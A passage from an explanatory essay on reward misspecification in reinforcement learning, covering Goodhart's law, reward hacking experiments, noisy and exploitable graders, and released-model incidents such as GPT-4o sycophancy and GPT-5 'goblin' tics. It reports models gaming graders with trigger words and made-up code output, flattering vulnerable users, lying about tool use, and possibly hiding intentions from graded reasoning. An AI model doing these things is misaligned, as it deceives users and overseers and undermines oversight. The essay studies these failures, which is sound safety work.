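In the railway table, human value first rises and then collapses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with geometry.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction that increases total reward fastest.

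Training that starts inside the solid moves along the proxy's arrow. If the angle between that arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

Suppose the arrows are 10 degrees apart and have a length of 1. Inside the solid, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.98. If the path hits a face that is perpendicular to the line halfway between the arrows, each further unit of movement along that face raises the proxy by 0.09 and lowers the true reward by 0.09. The angle between the arrows is still 10 degrees, but the face blocks any movement that would raise both rewards.

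Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees, with 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The proxies ranged from close copies of the true reward to unrelated ones, so this figure doesn't estimate how often small errors cause a fall. A fall was less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was smaller.

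If a developer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop training at a safe point. For an angle of 10 degrees, that point comes when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below about 17% of its gain inside the solid. Stopping there prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall, even though in many cases the actual true reward would have kept rising.

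### Nine flawed rewards

In the founding experiment on optimisation strength, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether larger agents trained on a flawed reward did worse on the true one. They used nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters in each agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

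| Error in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short journey times, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the vehicles on it. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road, a behaviour that tests with smaller networks would not have revealed. The average speed rose because the many vehicles on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never finished its journey.

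A proxy reward can be positively correlated with the true reward and still lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases of reward hacking, both early in training and after it. Optimising the wrong quantity can also be harmless. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points by passing checkpoints.

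Wrong weights usually did less harm than wrong quantities, which fits the calculation for the airline's weights. But nine hand-picked rewards are too few to establish a rule, and the errors differed in size as well as in kind.

One of the four misweighted rewards was found to be harmful, but that count also depends on how optimisation strength is measured. One of the three counted as harmless was an Atari reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did not make it harmful, but longer training did. The true reward rose at first, then fell as the proxy kept improving. In the traffic task, making an agent's actions more precise lowered the true reward without any increase in network size, while the proxy stayed roughly constant.

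A lower true reward is also not always a disaster. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but gave more insulin, which lowered the true reward because it counted only the expected cost of treatment. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's plan.

### Language models and learned rewards

Language models show the same rise and fall when they train against a reward model for too long, a problem known as overoptimisation. In an early case that Pan and colleagues cite, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise text using a reward model learned from human preferences. When they optimised this reward too strongly, people judged the summaries worse.

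Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a "gold standard" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a second reward model to imitate it, then used the imitation to train a language model. Karwowski and colleagues describe the gold score as following a Goodhart curve, rising and then falling as optimisation continued. The curve was less pronounced when the imitation was larger or had learned from more data.

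This suggests that a more accurate reward model makes overoptimisation less severe, as the geometry predicts for rewards whose arrows are closer together. But the experiment used models from the GPT-3 era, and the results may not carry over to today's much stronger ones. The researchers could also check the true reward at every step, which developers can't do in practice. A developer who sees only the proxy's score will see it keep rising after the replies have started to get worse.

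## Faulty graders: random mistakes and mistakes a model can exploit

Some tasks have answers that software can check, so developers can train on them without a reward model. Suppose the airline wants its assistant to calculate refunds. A grader, the program or model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning, can compare each amount with the correct one and award 1 or 0. Graders make mistakes too. One that compares text may reject "€1,200.00" because the answer key says "1200 euros", and one that is a language model may accept a wrong amount because the explanation sounds confident. Some mistakes only slow training down while others ruin it, and the number of mistakes doesn't reliably predict which will happen.

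### From a score to an update

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. The grader scores each answer, and the software turns the score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If two of eight refund calculations are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

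A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers rejected. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two in a single number:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

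Suppose the grader errs at random, so that its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then scores 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer scores the false-positive rate. J is the difference between these two averages. Dividing J by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, gives the difference in average advantage between right and wrong answers, J/σ.

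Let *p* be the probability that the model answers wrongly. The update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) × J/σ, because a model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails gives training little to compare. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in *p*(1 − *p*) again, so with a learning rate of η:

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

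Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The sign of J therefore determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common, and its size affects how fast this happens.

Suppose the assistant gets half its refunds wrong, and the grader accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. Then J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, the average score is 0.55, σ is about 0.50, and J/σ is about 1.41. J/σ would be 2 with a perfect grader, so the assistant learns about 70% as fast as it would with one. If the grader instead accepts 60% of the wrong refunds and rejects 50% of the right ones, J is −0.1. Wrong refunds then score 0.6 on average and right ones 0.5, so the assistant gets worse, at about a tenth of the speed at which it would improve with a perfect grader.

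In this theory, random errors slow training but don't change where the model ends up, as long as J is above zero. With a KL penalty, a smaller J also lowers the final accuracy, because it weakens the push from the grader, and training settles where that push balances the penalty's pull back to the starting model.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while flipping the grader's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the problems before training. The results below are averages over five runs.

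| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As J falls toward zero, the improvement shrinks roughly in line with it. There is a threshold at zero, and just below it the model forgets almost everything, a larger collapse than such a slightly negative J would suggest. Rad and colleagues point out that the software gave zero to replies that ran past the length limit, which may have added false negatives and lowered J. The runs also stopped after 1,410 steps, so we don't know whether the models with noisy graders would eventually have caught up.

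The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but under that part of their theory, the grader with false positives should do less harm. Their main formula explains the result better. When the model gets 87% of its answers wrong, J/σ is 1.55 for the grader whose only mistake is rejecting right answers and 0.68 for the one whose only mistake is accepting wrong ones. The first grader rewards few answers, all of them right, while the second rewards far more wrong answers than right ones. Once the model gets most answers right, J/σ is higher for the second grader.

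*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same asymmetry at lower error rates. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rejecting 10% of right answers lowered average accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8%, while accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8%.

### How much random error training can absorb

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, so that right answers to those questions scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for half the questions, which made right and wrong answers equally likely to be rewarded.

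Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why flipping whole questions does so little damage under GRPO. Reversing every score in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens to 40% of groups, the average update is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the correct one. It is weaker, but it points the same way. (Lv and colleagues used a different training method, so the calculation applies to their experiment only loosely.)

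In their own tests on short Python problems, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 20% of groups lowered Qwen3 8B's average score by less than one percentage point, and flipping 30% lowered it by two. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. Each setting had only three to six runs, so these estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

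Flipping the scores of individual answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought scattered errors would only make rewards sparser. If one answer in eight is right, reversing 10% of groups leaves the average update at 80% of its full strength. If the grader instead misjudges 10% of answers separately, it rewards nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, because there are seven times as many wrong answers to misjudge. The formula for J/σ then gives a strength of about 66%. Plesner and colleagues ran the individual-answer experiment only twice, although a single run with a second model gave a similar result.

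Tolerance of grading errors also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero. J is 0.4 at that error rate, and the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. In their view, a wrong answer from Qwen often contains sound reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded Qwen for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as it kept revisiting its reasoning until it reached the length limit.

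The 40% flips may have done little harm mainly because the model was Qwen, which can improve a lot even when nobody checks its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, describes several experiments that support this explanation. Entirely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen may also have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement comes from memorised problems and how much from the training method or the model's existing ability.

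Random errors can also lower performance substantially when the amount of training is fixed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, random flips under a fixed schedule and a KL penalty lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from omitting clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

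The theory behind J assumes that a grader's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Many real graders break this assumption. An exploitable error depends on some other feature of the output, so a model can learn to produce that feature and get the reward.

Suppose the assistant writes 90% of its refund calculations in plain steps, which are right 25% of the time, and 10% as computer code, which is right 5% of the time. A grader that randomly accepts 12% of wrong answers gives plain steps an average score of 0.34 and code 0.16. Plain steps still score higher, though the gap narrows from 0.20 to 0.18. Now suppose the grader is correct except that it accepts every answer containing code. It also accepts about 12% of all wrong answers at first, so J is 0.88 for both graders, and measuring it before training would not reveal the difference between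 them. But code now always scores 1, four times the average for plain steps, so training moves the assistant towards code even though code is right only 5% of the time. By the time every answer contains code, the grader accepts all wrong answers and J has fallen to zero.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and exploitable errors in a controlled experiment. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task for which software can generate endless new questions and always compute the right answer. They then added one deliberate mistake at a time to a perfect grader. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% of the test questions correctly and OLMo3-7B 16.2%. The table gives their accuracy after training.

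| The grader's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
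| Accepts any reply with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Neither keyword is harmful in itself, and a model could in principle add either one to a correct calculation. Models rewarded for the polite word did roughly that, putting it at the start and then reasoning mostly as before. But once nearly every reply contained the word, nearly all of them scored 1, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stopped at a plateau. Models rewarded for the programming word learned the style of writing that goes with it, producing code-like text and then making up the output of running it. Training rewarded this every time and penalised ordinary calculations that might have been right.

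The pattern held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, with other versions of the training method, and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

A grader that makes fewer mistakes can cause more damage. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower error rate at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. Training with the one-sided grader still went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because its errors pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

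Systematic false negatives are less dangerous because a model can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. But a model can't avoid the errors if the grader rejects every answer on a subject, because none of those answers can earn a reward.

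### Which triggers do damage

To find out why the two keywords had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 phrases of three tokens each, one training run per phrase. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether replies containing it tended to be right. For the second, they used the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect grader would give those replies. It is positive if the replies are better than average and negative if they are worse. Four of the phrases illustrate the results.

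| Share of replies containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase that usually appears in wrong answers causes collapse, because the model writes it often enough for the reward to reinforce it. A rarer phrase that usually appears in wrong answers tends to die out, because right answers also earn rewards and seldom contain it, so it becomes rarer as the model improves. Phrases that usually appear in right answers spread even if they start out rare, and lead to a plateau.

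Gupta and Joshi summarise this in a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The two are multiplied because accuracy falls only when both are present. If the model never writes the trigger, the product is zero, however bad the replies containing it would be. For instance, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming word during training and learned as if the grader were perfect.

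The rule is only a rough guide. The product is −0.017 for the phrase that caused collapse and −0.008 for the one that died out, so cutting it by about half changed the result from near-total failure to near-perfect training. The outcome changed at a threshold rather than in proportion to the product. The rule also does little to explain the plateaus, where the conditional advantage is positive but the model still learns much less than it could have.

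The trigger's reliability also matters. When the grader rewarded the programming word only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't learn to use the trigger and otherwise learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but a perfect grader's scores don't depend on how often the faulty one errs. A more likely reason is that a wrong answer with the trigger now earned only 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1. Once the model could get more than half the sums right by calculating, it earned more reward that way than by giving wrong answers with the trigger.

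Occasional use of a perfect grader helped in a similar way. Using one for every tenth training step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required one every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Graders that developers actually use

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand. Gupta and Joshi find that whether an ordinary grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it checks and who built it. When programs compare answers with a key, their mistakes are mostly rejections of right answers. On mathematics, almost everything they accept is right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. Language models used as graders more often accept wrong answers. In one test on MATH-500, such a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of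 right ones, which gives a J of about 0.5.

If those errors were random, training would take roughly twice as long. But a model can exploit some of them. One grader tended to accept replies that opened with a stock phrase, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of such a phrase. With another grader, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty replies that the grader accepted. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so one successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe. A more capable model may also find a trigger that a weaker one misses, just as the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation found a flaw in the reward.

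Some systematic errors give the model nothing to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that accept some wrong programs because they don't cover every case. According to Gupta and Joshi, these gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the false positives did not multiply over 800 steps. Wrong entries in an answer key had a more proportionate effect. When researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the entries replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced.

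Graders may also make more mistakes as a model improves. In one experiment, a grader without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The experiment compared separate models and didn't train any, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. The contrast between random and exploitable errors has a clear mechanism and has held up in several model families, so it is much more likely to apply to the largest current models than the exact error rates that training can tolerate.

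### Errors that do nothing, or help

A wrong score can also be harmless, or even speed up learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which errors have which effect by analysing which replies gain probability during training. In their simplest setting, each reply has its own adjustable number, which the softmax function converts into a probability. That number changes at a rate equal to the reply's current probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward.

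A bad reply that deserves a score of 0 but gets 0.1 still loses probability if the average is 0.6. Such an error is usually harmless unless the reply is actually one of the best. An error on a very rare reply also has almost no effect at first, because the reply's advantage is multiplied by its low probability.

Fluri and colleagues' warning about rare replies still stands, because it concerns full optimisation, whereas Shang and colleagues consider limited training. Shang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an error is harmless if its probability is below a threshold, but that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. A rare overrated reply that the airline could safely ignore in a short training run could still cause trouble in a long one.

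A grading error can help training when it lowers the reward for a mediocre reply. Suppose the best reply earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1, and that the assistant initially writes the mediocre reply 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. Both earn far more than the average reward, but the mediocre reply is a hundred times more common, so its logit (the number the model converts into a probability) initially rises about 89 times as fast. The mediocre reply soon takes up nearly all the probability, the average reward approaches 0.8, and learning almost stops before the best reply has become common. If the grader mistakenly gives the mediocre reply −1, training avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best reply is rare enough at the start.

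The same mechanism makes some false positives harmful even when the model doesn't end up preferring them. A bad reply that wrongly gets a middling score can slow training just as a mediocre reply does.

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests that each contained two formatting rules. One grader gave half a point for each rule the reply followed, and the other gave a point only if the reply followed both. When one rule was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy rule with half points, while it learned both with the stricter grader. When the rules were about equally easy, both graders worked well. But in some other cases with one easy and one hard rule, half points worked and the stricter grader failed, so a developer can't choose a grader based on the difficulty of the rules alone.

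These distinctions improve predictions about real reward models only a little. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and compared how much the language models improved with how accurately each reward model ranked replies. Ignoring ranking errors that are harmless according to their theory usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

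## Reward mistakes in released models and how they spread

Researchers planted most of the errors in the experiments above, so they knew what was wrong before training began. Developers of released models usually notice odd behaviour first and then have to look for the cause. OpenAI has published accounts of two such searches, one involving a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and the other a series of models that kept mentioning goblins.

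### Thumbs-up as a reward

Each update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025, combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately. OpenAI says the April 2025 update changed how customer feedback was used, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and how recent the training data was. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

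The signal was a reasonable one, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model went beyond compliments. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

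*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result: the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and earning reward, across the replies the model wrote before this training. To a first approximation, training makes agreeable replies more common if they score higher on average than the others.

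A modest change in weights can reverse that comparison. Suppose flattering replies score 0.1 lower than candid ones on the airline's main reward but 0.3 higher on customers' thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, flattering replies lead by 0.3*w* − 0.1(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* is 0.25. Raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore turns a 0.02 lead for candid replies into a 0.02 lead for flattering ones.

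How much the behaviour then changes depends on the strength of the KL penalty. The table shows how often the best policy gives flattering replies if the starting model does so 5% of the time.

| Penalty strength λ | Thumbs weight 0.2 | Thumbs weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.005 | 0.1% | 74% |

The new weight hardly matters when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak it turns a model that almost never flatters into one that usually does. If the original weights had captured everything the airline cared about, this change would reduce true reward by less than 0.02 per reply. The real update did more harm than you would expect from that figure, presumably because neither signal fully measured the harm of telling a vulnerable person that hunger is admirable.

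OpenAI published neither its weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time. It called its explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs signal likely contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of it the signal caused.

### Why the tests passed

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results with those of the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the measures in such tests, so the A/B test partly measured the same approval that the model had been partly trained to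 get. A test like this can't detect when users approve of bad answers.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given straight after a conversation can't show whether a month of praise left the user worse off.

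The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They could fix it within days because they had a good earlier version to restore. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to holding back models over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

### Goblins from a nerdy personality

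The second mistake took months to find. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. OpenAI also rewarded its models during training for playing this part well. That reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

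The first sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI investigated again and found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions.

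Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how uneven this was:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the ChatGPT average
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342 times the average

On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many goblins as other responses (the first figure divided by the second).

To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs that mentioned these creatures higher. This shows the direction of the error, but OpenAI did not publish its size.

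The bonus could have been small. OpenAI doesn't name its training method, but GRPO, for example, divides each reply's difference from its group's average score by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose eight replies are equally good and one gets an extra 0.01 for mentioning a goblin. Its advantage is then 2.65, the same as with an extra 1. Replies usually differ in other ways too, which dilutes the effect, but a small bias can still matter a lot when their scores are otherwise close. Rewarding creature words was therefore an exploitable error, though a mild one, because a model can add a goblin to a good answer without spoiling it.

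### Outside the personality

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses to people who had not chosen the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to the Nerdy condition. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions over training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 20 to 60 per 1,000 replies with the prompt, a rate 78 times lower without it would rise from about 0.26 to 0.77. Both rates would triple, but few users outside the Nerdy personality would notice.

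The softmax function may explain this pattern. If training raises a rare word's score by the same amount whatever the prompt, the word's probability rises by about the same factor everywhere. In that case, training would have increased the number of goblins without changing the ratio between the two groups. Most of the 78-fold gap would then come from something else, such as the prompt's instruction to use playful language or the kind of people who choose a nerdy chatbot.

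OpenAI concluded that the personality training caused the wider habit. The parallel rise is good evidence for that, but OpenAI did not report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a more direct test.

### How the habit reached the next model

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

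The goblin habit spread to the new model partly through the reuse of old outputs. Developers often use replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours mentions of goblins, those replies contain more of them, and a model fine-tuned on the replies already has the habit when its own reinforcement learning starts.

Suppose 1% of a model's replies mention goblins, and a biased reward makes such replies twice as likely to be kept as training examples. About 2% of the examples then mention goblins. If the next model copies that rate and the developer selects examples the same way, the share rises to about 3.9%, and after a third round to about 7.5%. Removing the biased reward at that point stops the growth, but the next model still learns from examples, 7.5% of which mention goblins. The developer therefore has to clean the data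 as well as correct the reward.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were relevant. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs, so someone has to look at the context to identify one, and word counts are not enough. It is unclear how much the reused examples contributed to GPT-5.5's tics, because the faulty reward may also have been active for part of its own training.

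GPT-5.5 had already been trained, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other animals or creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This restricted far more animals than the model had been overusing.

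### A mistake with no visible effect

Some flaws are harder to search for than goblins because no telltale word reveals them. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had accidentally been able to read the models' private reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), so rewards could depend on it. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI found no clear effect, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report. Redwood mostly agreed, but it did not rule out effects too subtle for OpenAI's tests, such as a model learning to leave rare signs of bad intentions out of its reasoning.

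Redwood Research also worried that later models could inherit such a flaw by training on the outputs of earlier ones. A developer who doesn't know what the flaw looks like can't filter it out the way OpenAI filtered out goblins.

The three mistakes differ on every feature of the response.

| Mistake | Magnitude | Breadth | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs signal in GPT-4o | Noticeable, but no published rate | Conversations on any subject | Potentially serious for vulnerable users |
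| Creature words in the Nerdy reward | "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1 | Other personalities and later models | Mostly a nuisance |
| Graders reading private reasoning | No clear change | Unknown | Probably slight, but hard to check |

The goblin habit spread furthest from its source and did the least damage. The flattery lasted only a few days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have received harmful replies even if such replies were rare.

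None of the three cases shows how much behaviour changes for a reward error of a known size. OpenAI did not publish how far off the rewards were in the first two. In the third, a faulty grader scored 1.5% of samples, but the fault may have changed the scores of only a few of them, or none.

### Which mistakes become public

These cases are also a poor guide to how often a small reward mistake has a large effect, because people seldom write about mistakes that do nothing. Suppose developers make 1,000 small mistakes, of which ten have striking effects. If they publish half of the striking cases and one in 500 of the others, readers will see about five striking cases and two dull ones. Readers might conclude that most small mistakes have striking effects, when only 1% do.

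Selection can also hide serious mistakes, because a developer may not notice a harmful change or may prefer not to publicise it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a similar error at Anthropic exposed private reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and had gone unnoticed through two earlier models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* reported that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that the industry had no standards for when and how to report such incidents. Later that month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The scheme is voluntary and doesn't cover behaviour that concerns nobody.

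Routine measurements of every release are less selective. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of nine changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The other 11 rose or fell by more, but none by more than a factor of about six. Lying about tool use rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, while claiming to do work in the background fell from 16 to 8.

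These figures cover everything that changed between two releases, including deliberate improvements, so they don't isolate the effect of reward mistakes. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, and for the typical behaviour, that variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next.

Even this list has gaps, because it covers only misbehaviour. The only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in this period was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It occurred 11 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 35 times in GPT-5.4. Goblin metaphors were also becoming more common in these models, but they were harmless, so the list leaves them out.

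## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

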